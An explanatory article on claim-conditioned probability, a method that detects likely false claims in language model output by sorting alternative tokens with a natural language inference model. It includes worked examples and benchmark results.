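# Claim-conditioned probability: detecting hallucinations by sorting alternative tokens with a language inference model

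## What claim-conditioned probability measures

Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) is a score for finding statements in a language model's output that are likely to be false. It uses the probabilities the model computed while writing the text, but excludes the uncertainty that comes from choosing between wordings or topics. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues introduced the method in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) and tested it on machine-written biographies of famous people.

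Claim-conditioned probability scores individual claims, which are short pieces of the output that each state one checkable fact, such as a date of birth. In the paper's tests, the Arabic biographies written by GPT-4 held about twenty claims each, and 92.5% of the claims that annotators checked were true. Readers have little chance of spotting the occasional false claim among so many true ones, so the method scores each claim separately instead of giving the whole answer one score.

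### Token probabilities and factual hallucinations

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, often three or four characters long. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. A decoding rule then picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling methods draw at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often. The chosen token is added to the text and the computation runs again, so the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*). Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) uses the alternatives at a position, which are the K most probable tokens or words there, including the one the model wrote.

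A factual hallucination is a plausible statement that conflicts with the facts. Researchers distinguish it from a faithfulness hallucination, which conflicts with a document or instruction in the prompt. The tests of claim-conditioned probability (CCP) concern factual hallucinations. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

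Their explanation is partly statistical. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has hardly seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect a model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong just after training on that text. Later training does not remove the problem, because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model can expect a higher score if it guesses.

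The three dates differed, so the model had evidently spread probability over many dates, and a score based on the probabilities can detect that. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call such errors confabulations, meaning wrong answers that change with something as irrelevant as the random seed. They distinguish confabulations from errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them. In a consistent error, the false word can have a very high probability, in which case a score based on probabilities cannot detect the error.

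### Why a low token probability is a poor sign

Flagging every claim whose words have low probabilities raises many false alarms, because a model divides its probability among all the ways of saying the same thing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. When asked which nation in North America has the most people, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gave "U.S. of A.", a rarer spelling of the same correct answer, a lower probability than "Canada". Longer claims also get lower probabilities, even when they are true, because the probabilities of their words multiply. Ten words with a probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of about 0.35.

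Token entropy looks at all the alternatives instead of only the word written. It measures how widely the probability spreads:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of alternative k, usually rescaled so that the alternatives under consideration sum to one. If one token has all the probability, H is zero; it is highest when all tokens are equally likely. The formula contains no term for meaning. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Token Contradiction*, illustrate the consequence with a model answer about a price. After "$1," the model had both "699" and "499" as likely continuations, which are two different prices. After "$1,699 with" it had "an" and "the", and nothing factual hangs on which one follows. Suppose the probability splits evenly in both places. Token entropy is then ln 2, or about 0.69, both times.

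### Three kinds of uncertainty

Fadeeva and colleagues sort the spread at each word into three kinds.

Claim type uncertainty is uncertainty about what kind of fact to state next. After "She graduated in", a model might continue with a year or a field of study. Both can be true, and the order in which a biography gives them doesn't affect its accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, produced by the model Vicuna 13b, the alternatives at one position were mostly years but included "Norway". Because "Norway" would begin a different type of claim, its probability is not evidence against the year.

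Surface form uncertainty is uncertainty about which wording to use for the same meaning. The paper's example is the choice between "art" and "painting". These are not exact synonyms, since everyone who studied painting studied art, but not the reverse. The paper deliberately counts broader terms along with synonyms, on the grounds that such a substitution changes a text's style but not its factual accuracy.

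Claim uncertainty is uncertainty about which fact to state once the kind of fact is settled, such as whether to give someone's field of study as "painting", "acting" or "sculpture", or which year to give. If the text says "painting", which has 40% of the probability, and "acting" and "sculpture" share the rest, then most of the probability is on statements that disagree with the text. Claim uncertainty therefore tends to indicate whether a claim is true, which is why CCP tries to isolate it. It is an imperfect indicator because some people study two subjects, and a model can put 95% of its probability on a wrong year.

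A biography of Madonna shows the intended effect. Fadeeva and colleagues compared CCP with maximum probability, a baseline that multiplies the probabilities of the words in a claim. The baseline highlighted a true claim, while CCP highlighted the passage that gave a wrong number of awards. They chose the example to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Natural language inference

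To separate the three kinds automatically, a program has to detect that "art" agrees with "painting" and that "acting" does not. CCP uses a natural language inference (NLI) model for this. An NLI model is a classifier that takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns one of three labels: entailment, contradiction or neutral. The premise "She graduated in 1962 with a degree in painting" entails "She has a degree", because anyone who accepts the premise would also take the hypothesis to be true. The same premise contradicts "She never went to university" and is neutral towards "She was born in Rome". The order of the two texts matters, because having a degree does not entail having one in painting.

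NLI models learn from large collections of sentence pairs written for the purpose. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) released 570,000 pairs based on image captions. Crowd workers saw a photograph's caption but not the photograph, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false (*Grounded Textual Entailment*, 2018). *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) released a second corpus, known as MultiNLI or MNLI, with 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. The standard NLI model in CCP is a version of the language model DeBERTa with 350 million parameters, trained on MNLI.

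CCP treats entailment as a sign that an alternative has the same meaning as the word in the text, contradiction as a sign that it states a different fact of the same kind, and neutral as a sign that it starts on a different kind of fact. But the crowd workers used neutral for a sentence that might be true, whether or not it changed the subject. An NLI model might therefore reasonably label "She studied painting" and "She studied acting" neutral, since both could be true of one person. CCP would then drop "acting" from the calculation as a change of subject, making the claim look more reliable than it is. Fadeeva and colleagues list the borrowed classifier first among their method's limitations and call for closer study of how it behaves across domains and genres.

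### Semantic entropy, the earlier idea

The use of NLI to discount differences in wording came from work on whole answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*. The language model first samples several answers to the same question. An NLI model then compares the answers in pairs and groups two together if each entails the other in the context of the question. Finally, the method adds up the probabilities within each group and computes entropy over the groups instead of the individual answers.

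Kuhn and colleagues use the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94, and grouping doesn't change it because the answers all differ in meaning. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", ordinary entropy is still 0.94, but semantic entropy falls to 0.33 because the two Paris answers form one group with a probability of 0.9. Kuhn and colleagues also checked the grouping by hand on 300 answers, and it agreed with their labels 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

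Semantic entropy removes surface form uncertainty. This is enough for a short question, because the question determines what kind of fact the answer must state. Long texts are harder because they also have claim type uncertainty. When Farquhar and colleagues studied biographies written by GPT-4, they noted that a regenerated sentence might describe the person's family one time and profession the next. Those sentences differ in meaning but do not contradict each other. To address this, they split the biography into claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question.

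CCP works on the single answer that the user already has, so no one has to write questions or generate the text again. At each word, it substitutes the alternatives one by one, and the NLI model compares each resulting text with the original. The word's score is the probability of the entailing alternatives divided by the combined probability of the entailing and contradicting alternatives. This leaves out neutral alternatives, and with them claim type uncertainty. "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" differ from the first word, and a comparison of single words cannot show that they mean the same thing, as a comparison of whole sentences can. Fadeeva and colleagues acknowledge that larger units, such as noun phrases, might be a sounder basis linguistically.

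### What the score needs and what it leaves out

CCP needs the probabilities of the alternatives at every word. This makes it a white-box method, unlike black-box methods, which use only the finished text. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has these probabilities, but users of a commercial service depend on what the provider releases. In the 2024 experiments, OpenAI's interface returned at most five alternatives per position for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, while the method normally used ten. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025), in *MUCH*, a benchmark for such scores, respond that the provider is mainly responsible for the reliability of a model's output and does have access to the probabilities.

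The calculation uses no outside source of facts, such as an encyclopedia or search engine. This avoids the work of storing and searching one, but it limits what a score can mean. *A new approach to identify LLM hallucinations* (2024), an article from MBZUAI, the university where several of the method's developers work, explains that CCP highlights passages in which the model lacks confidence and does not indicate whether a claim is factual. A false claim that the model learned from its training data can therefore get a good score. The method is also of limited use for events after the training data ends.

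### ROC-AUC and PR-AUC

Researchers judge scores like CCP by how well they rank false claims above true ones. The two usual measures are the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC-AUC) and the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC).

ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen true one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. If ten claims are ranked from most to least uncertain, and only the first and fourth are false, there are sixteen pairs of one false and one true claim. The first claim ranks above all eight true claims and the fourth ranks above six, so fourteen of the sixteen pairs are in the right order and the ROC-AUC is 0.875. For comparison, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 across the thirty combinations of task and model that Farquhar and colleagues tested on whole answers,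 and entropy without grouping by meaning averaged 0.691.

PR-AUC better reflects the experience of someone who has to check the flagged claims. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of all false claims that are flagged. In the same list, flagging only the top claim gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Catching the other false claim requires flagging the top four, two of which are true, so precision falls to 0.5. The PR-AUC is the average of the two precisions, 0.75.

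ROC-AUC and PR-AUC can differ widely when false claims are rare. If every true claim in the list is replaced with ten true claims in the same place, ROC-AUC is still 0.875. But a user now has to flag 22 claims to catch both false ones, precision at that point is 0.09, and PR-AUC drops to about 0.55. Guessing gives a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of false claims, so a PR-AUC is hard to interpret without knowing that share. In the English biographies of 2024, an automatic fact-checker found no support for 28.9% of the claims by the model Mistral 7b and 10.6% of those by GPT-3.5-turbo. A PR-AUC of 0.3 would therefore be close to guessing for Mistral 7b but well above it for GPT-3.5-turbo.

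Some studies use only part of the precision-recall curve. In *Kernel Token Contradiction*, Dentan and colleagues average precision up to 20% recall, the point at which the flags have caught 20 of every 100 false claims. They argue that a tool in daily use must raise few false alarms, and that performance at the top of the ranking therefore matters most. Precision is normally highest there, so these scores are higher than a PR-AUC over the full recall range.

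## The formula and a worked example

For each word, claim-conditioned probability (CCP) estimates how likely the model was to state this particular fact, given that it was going to state a fact of this kind. Fadeeva and colleagues write it as a conditional probability:

CCP(x) = P(M | T)

Here x is the word the model wrote, M is the meaning of the text up to and including x, and T is its claim type, such as a field of study or a year of birth. Every probability in the derivation also depends on the words before x, but the formulas omit this condition for brevity.

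### From meanings to words

A language model supplies probabilities for tokens but none for meanings or claim types, so the derivation has to replace P(M | T) with something that a program can add up. The definition of conditional probability gives

P(M | T) = P(M and T) / P(T)

Fadeeva and colleagues then assume that each meaning belongs to only one claim type. If that is so, a text with meaning M always has type T, and P(M and T) is the same as P(M):

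CCP(x) = P(M) / P(T)

Both of these are sums over words. P(M) is the combined probability of all the words that would have given the text the same meaning, including x itself. P(T) is the combined probability of all the words that would have kept the text on the same kind of fact, whatever they said about it:

CCP(x) = Σ p(words with the same meaning) / Σ p(words with the same claim type)

Every word in the numerator is also in the denominator, so the result lies between 0 and 1. Given the assumption, the ratio is exact if the sums cover every possible word and the words are sorted correctly. In practice, the sums cover only the K most probable alternatives, and an NLI model sorts them. Fadeeva and colleagues present using an NLI model as one of several ways to decide which words share a meaning or a claim type.

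### When one meaning has two claim types

The assumption is reasonable for "She studied painting", which states only a field of study. It can fail when the text so far leaves the claim type open. Suppose a biography has reached "She was an" and the model writes "American", with a probability of 0.50. The sentence may be giving her nationality, or it may continue as "American football coach" and give her job. The text up to "American" is the same in both cases, so it has one meaning, but that meaning belongs to two claim types.

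Suppose "American" has a probability of 0.50, of which 0.30 leads to the nationality and 0.20 to the job, and "Austrian", with 0.10, always leads to the nationality. If the model is stating her nationality, the correct conditional probability is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 0.75. The ratio of sums can't divide the probability of "American" between the two readings, so it counts the 0.20 for her job as support for the claim about her nationality. The result is 0.50/0.60, or 0.83, which makes the word look somewhat safer than it is.

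Prepositions are an even clearer case, since "She studied in" could be followed by a city or a year. They do little harm when they appear in the generated text, because CCP automatically gives function words such as "in" and "the" a score of 1.

### The working rule

The label that the NLI model gives an alternative decides where its probability goes:

- The probability of an entailing alternative goes into the numerator and the denominator.
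- The probability of a contradicting alternative goes into the denominator only.
- The probability of a neutral alternative goes into neither.

If E is the total probability of the entailing alternatives and C that of the contradicting ones, then

CCP = E / (E + C)

This rule needs no list of claim types such as "field of study" or "year of birth". An alternative counts as the same type if it agrees with or contradicts what the text says.

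*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba et al., 2026) describes CCP as depending on whether alternative tokens preserve or alter the meaning of the claim. Alternatives that do neither also matter, because excluding them makes the score a share of E + C rather than of the model's total probability. A CCP of 0.9 means that entailing alternatives have 90% of E + C, however small that sum is. If E is 0.09 and C is 0.01, the score is 0.9 even though 90% of the probability was on the excluded alternatives.

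The method's developers also publish it as software in LM-Polygraph, an open-source library of uncertainty scores. *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.claim_conditioned_probability* always counts the written word as entailing, whatever label the NLI model returns when it compares the word with itself. E is therefore never zero, and the ratio is always defined.

A word's CCP is never lower than its ordinary probability. E includes the probability of the written word, and E + C cannot be more than 1, so dividing E by E + C cannot lower it. The size of the increase depends on the alternatives. If a word has a probability of 0.40 and the remaining 0.60 is on synonyms, its CCP is 1. If the word is a year and the remaining 0.60 is on other years, its CCP stays at 0.40.

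Besides removing false alarms, CCP sometimes catches errors that ordinary probability misses, according to Fadeeva and colleagues. They attribute this to the cut-off, the level of uncertainty at which a user flags a claim. CCP gives harmless words lower uncertainty scores, so the user can lower the cut-off without flagging as many true claims.

### "She studied painting"

The following example uses invented probabilities for the last word of "She studied painting". The labels are the ones the method is meant to produce.

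| Alternative | Probability | Label | In numerator | In denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| painting (written) | 0.40 | entailing | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| art | 0.20 | entailing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| acting | 0.15 | contradicting | – | 0.15 |
| sculpture | 0.10 | contradicting | – | 0.10 |
| in | 0.10 | neutral | – | – |
| at | 0.05 | neutral | – | – |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.60 | 0.85 |

CCP is 0.60/0.85, or 0.71, compared with a raw probability of 0.40. Counting "art" together with "painting" removes surface form uncertainty and raises the figure from 0.40 to 0.60. Leaving out "in" and "at", which would have begun a statement about where or when she studied, removes claim type uncertainty and raises it to 0.71. The remaining 0.29 is the share of "acting" and "sculpture", which represents claim uncertainty.

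Token entropy for the same six alternatives is 1.58, close to the maximum of 1.79 for six equally likely words, so by this measure the model was nearly as uncertain as it could be. CCP indicates less uncertainty because much of the spread in probability concerns wording and order.

The model may be overconfident, so a CCP of 0.71 does not mean the claim has a 71% chance of being true. Fadeeva and colleagues did not study whether the scores match how often claims are true, though they note that users could adjust the scores afterwards like any other probabilities. To score a whole claim, the method multiplies the CCPs of its words and subtracts the product from 1, so a higher score means more uncertainty.

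### How a change of label moves the score

The NLI model can disagree with the labels in the table. The probabilities stay the same when it does, but they move between groups:

| Change | Calculation | CCP |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.60/0.85 | 0.71 |
| "art" becomes neutral | 0.40/0.65 | 0.62 |
| "art" becomes contradicting | 0.40/0.85 | 0.47 |
| "sculpture" becomes neutral | 0.60/0.75 | 0.80 |
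| "acting" and "sculpture" both become neutral | 0.60/0.60 | 1.00 |
| "in" becomes contradicting | 0.60/0.95 | 0.63 |

"Art" could plausibly receive any of the three labels. Studying painting implies studying art but not the reverse, so the label depends on which text is the NLI model's premise. Compared with entailment, a neutral label lowers the claim's score by 0.09 because it removes 0.20 from both the numerator and the denominator. A contradiction label lowers it by 0.24 because it removes 0.20 from the numerator only.

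CCP is more sensitive to changes in C than in E when the entailing group is larger, as it usually is for a confident model. A small addition to E raises CCP by C/(E + C)² times the amount added, while a small addition to C lowers it by E/(E + C)² times that amount. In the example, these factors are 0.35 and 0.83. Mislabeling a harmless alternative such as "in" as a contradiction lowers the score from 0.71 to 0.63.

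The NLI model's labels, and any errors in them, can generally change CCP more when the language model gave the written word a lower probability. If that probability is 0.95, CCP lies between 0.95 and 1 however the alternatives are labelled. If it is 0.02 and a single alternative has 0.60, CCP is 0.03 when the alternative is labelled a contradiction and 1 when it is labelled neutral.

The change that takes the score to 1 in the table is correct by a strict definition of "neutral". *Reverse-engineering NLI* (Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) examines which logical relations the three labels stand for, using the corpus of sentence pairs based on image captions. Its favoured candidate readings use the logic of possibility and necessity. On these readings, a hypothesis is neutral if it could be either true or false when the premise is true. One person can study several subjects, so "acting"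 and "sculpture" are both neutral towards "painting". Both therefore drop out of the denominator, leaving no measured claim uncertainty.

The figure of 0.71 therefore depends on the NLI model using a looser standard, by which two different answers to the same question conflict. Facts that can have only one value do not need the looser standard. Suppose the text says "She was born in 1958", and the alternatives are "1958" with probability 0.60, "1959" with 0.15, "1957" with 0.10 and two places totalling 0.15. CCP is again 0.60/0.85, or 0.71, and the strict definition gives the same result, since nobody is born in two different years and a place of birth is compatible with any year. CCP is therefore better justified for facts such as dates of birth and death than for subjects studied, jobs held or prizes won, because a person can have several of those.

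### Comparison with the written word only

The NLI model compares each alternative only with the written word, not with the other alternatives. A comment in LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.greedy_alternatives_nli* reads "Only calculate NLI with greedy token", where the greedy token is the one the language model wrote under greedy decoding.

Comparing the alternatives only with the written word saves many runs of the NLI model. Ten alternatives, including the written word, form 45 pairs, of which nine contain the written word. The library runs each comparison in both directions, so it needs 18 runs instead of 90 for each word it scores.

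The drawback is that the groups may not form a consistent set of meanings. The derivation assumes that each word belongs to exactly one meaning, but labels from an NLI model may not fit that assumption. "She studied painting" entails "She studied art" and, by the looser standard, contradicts "She studied sculpture". But "She studied sculpture" also entails "She studied art". "Art" is compatible with either subject, yet the calculation counts its full 0.20 in favour of "painting" because that is the word in the text.

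Scoring each subject as if the model had written it shows the double counting. "Painting" gets 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. "Sculpture" would get its own 0.10 plus the 0.20 for "art", or 0.30/0.85 = 0.35. "Acting", which contradicts the other three, would get 0.15/0.85, or 0.18. These scores add up to 1.24, but the probabilities of statements that exclude one another cannot add up to more than 1. The excess is the share of "art", which is counted toward both painting and sculpture. Dividing "art" between the two in proportion to their own probabilities would give "painting" a score of 0.66 instead of 0.71.

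Blanck and colleagues work out which labels follow logically from others, and their results show what CCP could check if it compared more pairs. On all three of the readings they consider, if one text entails a second and the second contradicts a third, the first must contradict the third. So if the NLI model labels "painting" as entailing "art" and "art" as contradicting "acting", it should also label "painting" as contradicting "acting". If it labels that last pair neutral instead, its labels are inconsistent, but CCP cannot detect this because it never compares "art" with "acting". Two statements need not contradict each other, however, just because a text entails one and contradicts the other. For example, "painting" entails "art" and contradicts "sculpture", but "art" and "sculpture" are compatible.

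Other methods compare the alternatives with each other. Semantic entropy groups whole answers by comparing them in pairs. In *Kernel Token Contradiction*, Dentan and colleagues score contradiction between all pairs of 24 candidate tokens, which is 276 pairs at each position. This is practical because they replace the NLI model with a quick comparison based on word counts from Wikipedia.

Unlike CCP, their score and token entropy also do not depend on which candidate the model wrote. Suppose a model gives one price a probability of 0.60 and a contradictory price 0.40. Their score and token entropy are the same whichever price appears in the text, while CCP is 0.60 for the more probable price and 0.40 for the other. This is an advantage for CCP when the text is randomly sampled, because the reader wants to know about the price in the text rather than the token position in general.

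### Improbable words with a score of 1

If a written word has a probability of 0.02 and none of its alternatives contradicts it, C is zero and CCP is 0.02/0.02 = 1, which is the maximum whatever the word's probability.

Such words are rare under greedy decoding. For the most probable token to have a probability of only 0.02, the probability must be spread over at least fifty tokens. Sampling produces improbable words more often, since it can draw a word with probability 0.02 even when another has 0.60. For the MUCH benchmark, Dentan and colleagues had models sample their answers at two settings of randomness and applied CCP to the results. Only four of the 6,448 answers contained a token from outside the 24 most probable, and they excluded those four. Agnimo and colleagues computed CCP and other scores for existing answers by running the text through the model again to recover the probability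 of each token. In both studies, the word in the text is not necessarily the most probable alternative. The program therefore has to compare the alternatives with the word actually written, because a comparison with the most probable one would score a claim that the text doesn't make.

An improbable word should score 1 if its alternatives would change only the topic or the wording. After "She later", a biography could continue with "married", "taught", "moved", "published" or dozens of other verbs, none of which contradicts the others. In "She later married an engineer", the low probability of "married" mostly reflects how many other facts the text could have given. Any doubt about the husband's profession can still show at "engineer", where the alternatives include "lawyer" and "doctor". Similarly, "celebrated" may have a probability of 0.02 because the rest of the probability is on "famous"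 and "renowned", which would support the same claim.

But suppose the claim is only that she later married, and she never did. The word "married" then expresses the whole claim, and its score is still 1. The score would fall only if the model gave some probability to a word that began a denial, such as "remained" in "remained single". Biographies mostly relate what people did, so the ten most probable alternatives may well not include such a word. They could be the same verbs whether the model has information about a marriage or not. A score of 1 here means only that none of these alternatives contradicted the claim, which is much weaker than evidence that the claim is true.

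A neutral label can also hide an error. If sampling produces "painting" with probability 0.02 when "acting" had 0.60, the language model strongly favoured a different answer. But an NLI model that keeps to the strict definition will label "acting" neutral, so the calculation will leave out the disagreement.

The limit on the number of alternatives has a similar but milder effect. Suppose a model gives all 31 possible days of the month for someone's birth the same probability, about 0.03. Calculated over all 31 days, CCP would be 0.03. With ten alternatives, the denominator includes only ten days, so CCP is 0.10. More generally, when the written token is the most probable of K alternatives, its CCP cannot fall below 1/K, even if all the others contradict it, because none of them is more probable. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.1 with ten alternatives and 0.2 with the five that OpenAI's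 interface provided in the 2024 experiments.

A user can partly distinguish these cases by recording E + C along with the score. In the painting example, E + C is 0.85, so the score reflects most of the model's probability. For the improbable word with no contradicting alternatives, it is 0.02, and a single contradicting alternative with probability 0.02 would halve the score. When E + C is low, the score is based on little of the model's probability, either because the model had many topics to choose from or because the NLI model wrongly discarded competing alternatives as neutral, so a low value doesn't show that the claim is false.

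Fadeeva and colleagues give some examples of false claims with low uncertainty. Human annotators marked "Van Gogh was a pastor" as false, but its claim uncertainty was 0.141 (the CCPs of its words multiplied to 0.859). The true claim "Tiger Woods is a professional golfer" had a higher uncertainty of 0.276. The paper gives only the final figures, and two explanations fit the Van Gogh one. The model may have been confident that he was a pastor, or it may have given most of its probability to words such as "painter", which an NLI model could label neutral because a pastor can also be a painter.

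## How well the score separates true claims from false ones

CCP can miss errors, such as the false claim that Van Gogh was a pastor. In most tests from 2024 to 2026, its ROC-AUC is between 0.6 and 0.8, which is better than guessing. It usually does slightly better than token entropy or the raw probability of the words, but its lead has shrunk since the first tests. In one recent comparison, token entropy was slightly better at the top of the ranking.

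### Biographies of famous people

Fadeeva and colleagues had seven models write biographies of up to 256 tokens in English, Chinese, Arabic or Russian, about 100 people per language. For English, they took the names from a GPT-4 list of the most famous people since 1900. GPT-4 split the English texts into claims, and an OpenAI model then listed the words each claim came from so that a program could look up their probabilities. For the model Vicuna 13b, matching claims to words failed for about 5% of the claims, which the researchers left out.

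Four of the models wrote the English biographies, which contained 12,723 claims. This was too many to check by hand, so the researchers relied on FactScore, an automatic fact-checker that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and uses ChatGPT to check whether they support each claim. In this test, a claim counts as "false" if FactScore found no support for it.

| Model | Claims | Unsupported | ROC-AUC: CCP | ROC-AUC: raw probability | ROC-AUC: token entropy | PR-AUC: CCP |
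|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7b | 3,824 | 28.9% | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Vicuna 13b | 3,617 | 21.8% | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Jais 13b | 1,407 | 15.7% | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3,875 | 10.6% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

CCP had the highest ROC-AUC for all four models. It beat raw probability by 0.04 to 0.07, and the reported margins of error for the two scores are 0.03 to 0.05. The lead for any one model could therefore be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain a lead for all four.

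CCP's PR-AUC results are less impressive. Its PR-AUC was about twice that of guessing for Jais 13b, but only 0.05 above guessing for Mistral 7b. For GPT-3.5-turbo, CCP scored 0.14, while P(True) scored 0.17. P(True) is the probability that the model answers "True" when asked whether its own claim is true.

Every score became less accurate as the researchers included more sentences from each biography. They suggest that models begin with well-known facts and then have to move on to more obscure ones. For Vicuna 13b, the share of supported claims also fell as the text went on.

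### Claims checked by people

FactScore makes mistakes, so two annotators also checked 100 of Vicuna 13b's English claims against Wikipedia. A claim counted as supported only if both accepted it. FactScore's verdict matched the annotators' on 77.2% of the claims. They disagreed on the claim that Heisenberg became director of the Max Planck Institute, which FactScore rejected and the annotators accepted. CCP was also wrong about this claim, giving it the maximum uncertainty of 1. It correctly gave a high uncertainty, 0.819, to the claim that Marie Stopes died on 20 October 1958; she died on 2 October.

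Measured against the annotators' labels, CCP had a ROC-AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for token entropy, 0.68 for P(True) and 0.67 for raw probability. FactScore reached 0.72. Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that scores based on uncertainty can compete with fact-checkers that consult outside sources.

A sample of 100 claims, only about 30 of them false, is too small to establish this. The usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% range of roughly 0.67 to 0.89 around CCP's 0.78, and FactScore's result is well within that range. The sample also seems to have been easier than average. CCP scored 0.74 on it using FactScore's labels, but only 0.66 on the full set of Vicuna claims.

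ROC-AUC also puts FactScore at a disadvantage, because FactScore gives only a yes-or-no verdict on each claim. It cannot rank one rejected claim above another, as CCP can with its scores. For a yes-or-no method, ROC-AUC is the average of the share of false claims it rejects and the share of true claims it accepts. The result therefore shows that CCP was roughly as good as FactScore on this sample, but it is weak evidence that CCP was better.

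FactScore works only in English, so people labelled all the claims in the other languages. CCP had a ROC-AUC of 0.64 for Yi 6b in Chinese, 0.66 for Jais 13b in Arabic and 0.68 for Vikhr 7b in Russian. It beat the next-best score by 0.05 in Arabic and Russian, but by only 0.01 in Chinese, where P(True) came second.

For GPT-4 in Arabic, CCP's ROC-AUC was 0.56, barely above guessing. This figure is very uncertain because only about 15 of the 200 claims people checked were false. But CCP still reached only 0.58 for GPT-3.5-turbo, which had about 400 unsupported claims. CCP scored lowest in the study on these two OpenAI models.

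The researchers suggest that CCP did worse on GPT-3.5-turbo because it had only five alternatives per position. This probably explains only part of the gap, because cutting the number from ten to five in a separate test lowered ROC-AUC by just 0.02. A stronger model may also be less uncertain when it makes a mistake, but the researchers did not test this. The later studies applied CCP only to open-weight models, mostly small ones, so their results may not apply to larger models.

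### Short answers in four languages

Comparing a new score with CCP originally meant generating new text, because existing datasets did not include probabilities for the alternative tokens. Dentan and colleagues released the MUCH benchmark in November 2025 to fix this. It contains 4,873 answers in English, French, Spanish and German, with 24 logits (the raw numbers from which a model computes its probabilities) for each token.

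The questions come from Mu-SHROOM, an earlier hallucination dataset that provides a Wikipedia page containing the answer to each question. Four open-weight models answered every question twice, at two randomness settings. They were Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 8B and two Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters (version 3.1) and one with 3 billion (version 3.2). The prompt asked for concise answers, which averaged about 25 tokens. A program then used punctuation and function words to divide the answers into claims, many of which are sentence fragments.

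GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 separately labelled each claim, using excerpts from the Wikipedia page. The researchers kept an answer only if the two models' labels matched on every claim in it. This removed about a quarter of the answers but two fifths of the claims, because the labels were more likely to differ somewhere in a long answer. The discarded answers averaged 8.5 claims and the remaining ones 4.3.

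Two people then checked 200 of the remaining answers. Their agreement with the automatic labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.82 and 0.85, and their agreement with each other was 0.92. The labels are therefore fairly reliable. But the filter removed the claims that were hardest to judge. If CCP also ranks those claims less accurately, it will perform better on MUCH than in ordinary use.

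The way the program divides answers into fragments probably also makes the task easier. If a model answers "The first Carolingian king was Clovis", only "Clovis" counts as false under the labelling instructions. The opening words count as true, and the model is likely to give them high probabilities because they mostly repeat the question. Fragments like these are easy to rank correctly with any of the scores.

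CCP had a ROC-AUC of 0.772 on MUCH, compared with 0.737 for token entropy and 0.732 for the probability of the written token. Dentan and colleagues note that CCP's ROC-AUC is close to the 0.74 that another 2025 benchmark, built on the LM-Polygraph library, reported for it on English text by Mistral 7B. CCP's PR-AUC was 0.639, against 0.591 for token entropy. On average, about 30% of the claims in an answer were false, so both methods did far better than guessing.

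Even so, CCP missed many errors. With a cut-off that flagged 10% of the true claims, it flagged 48% of the false ones. In a collection of 1,000 claims, 300 of them false, it would flag 144 false claims and 70 true ones. Two thirds of the flags would be correct, but it would miss the other 156 false claims. A stricter cut-off that made 80% of the flags correct would find only 23.5% of the false claims, or about 70 of the 300. The researchers consider this too low for reliable use.

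### The whole ranking and the top of the ranking

In August 2026, Dentan and colleagues compared CCP with their own score, Kernel Token Contradiction, which needs no NLI model. Their main test set has 698 human-labeled answers, containing 9,359 claims, from 16 models in families such as Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, Pythia and Bloom. It includes the 200 hand-checked answers from MUCH. The other 498 answers come from Mu-SHROOM and are much longer, so they contain about nine tenths of the claims.

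The researchers also used the 19,884 claims in the 4,673 MUCH answers that had only automatic labels. The table gives the best result for each score on each measure. It includes SAR, which gives more weight to tokens that matter more to the meaning. PR-AUC here covers only recall up to 20%.

| Score | Human labels: ROC-AUC | Human labels: PR-AUC | Automatic labels: ROC-AUC | Automatic labels: PR-AUC |
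|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.691 | 0.69 | 0.775 | 0.94 |
| Kernel Token Contradiction | 0.680 | 0.78 | 0.752 | 0.94 |
| SAR | 0.677 | 0.67 | 0.750 | 0.91 |
| Token entropy | 0.673 | 0.70 | 0.737 | 0.89 |

CCP ranked the claims in the human-labelled answers best overall, but Kernel Token Contradiction was clearly best at the top of the ranking, where even token entropy did slightly better than CCP.

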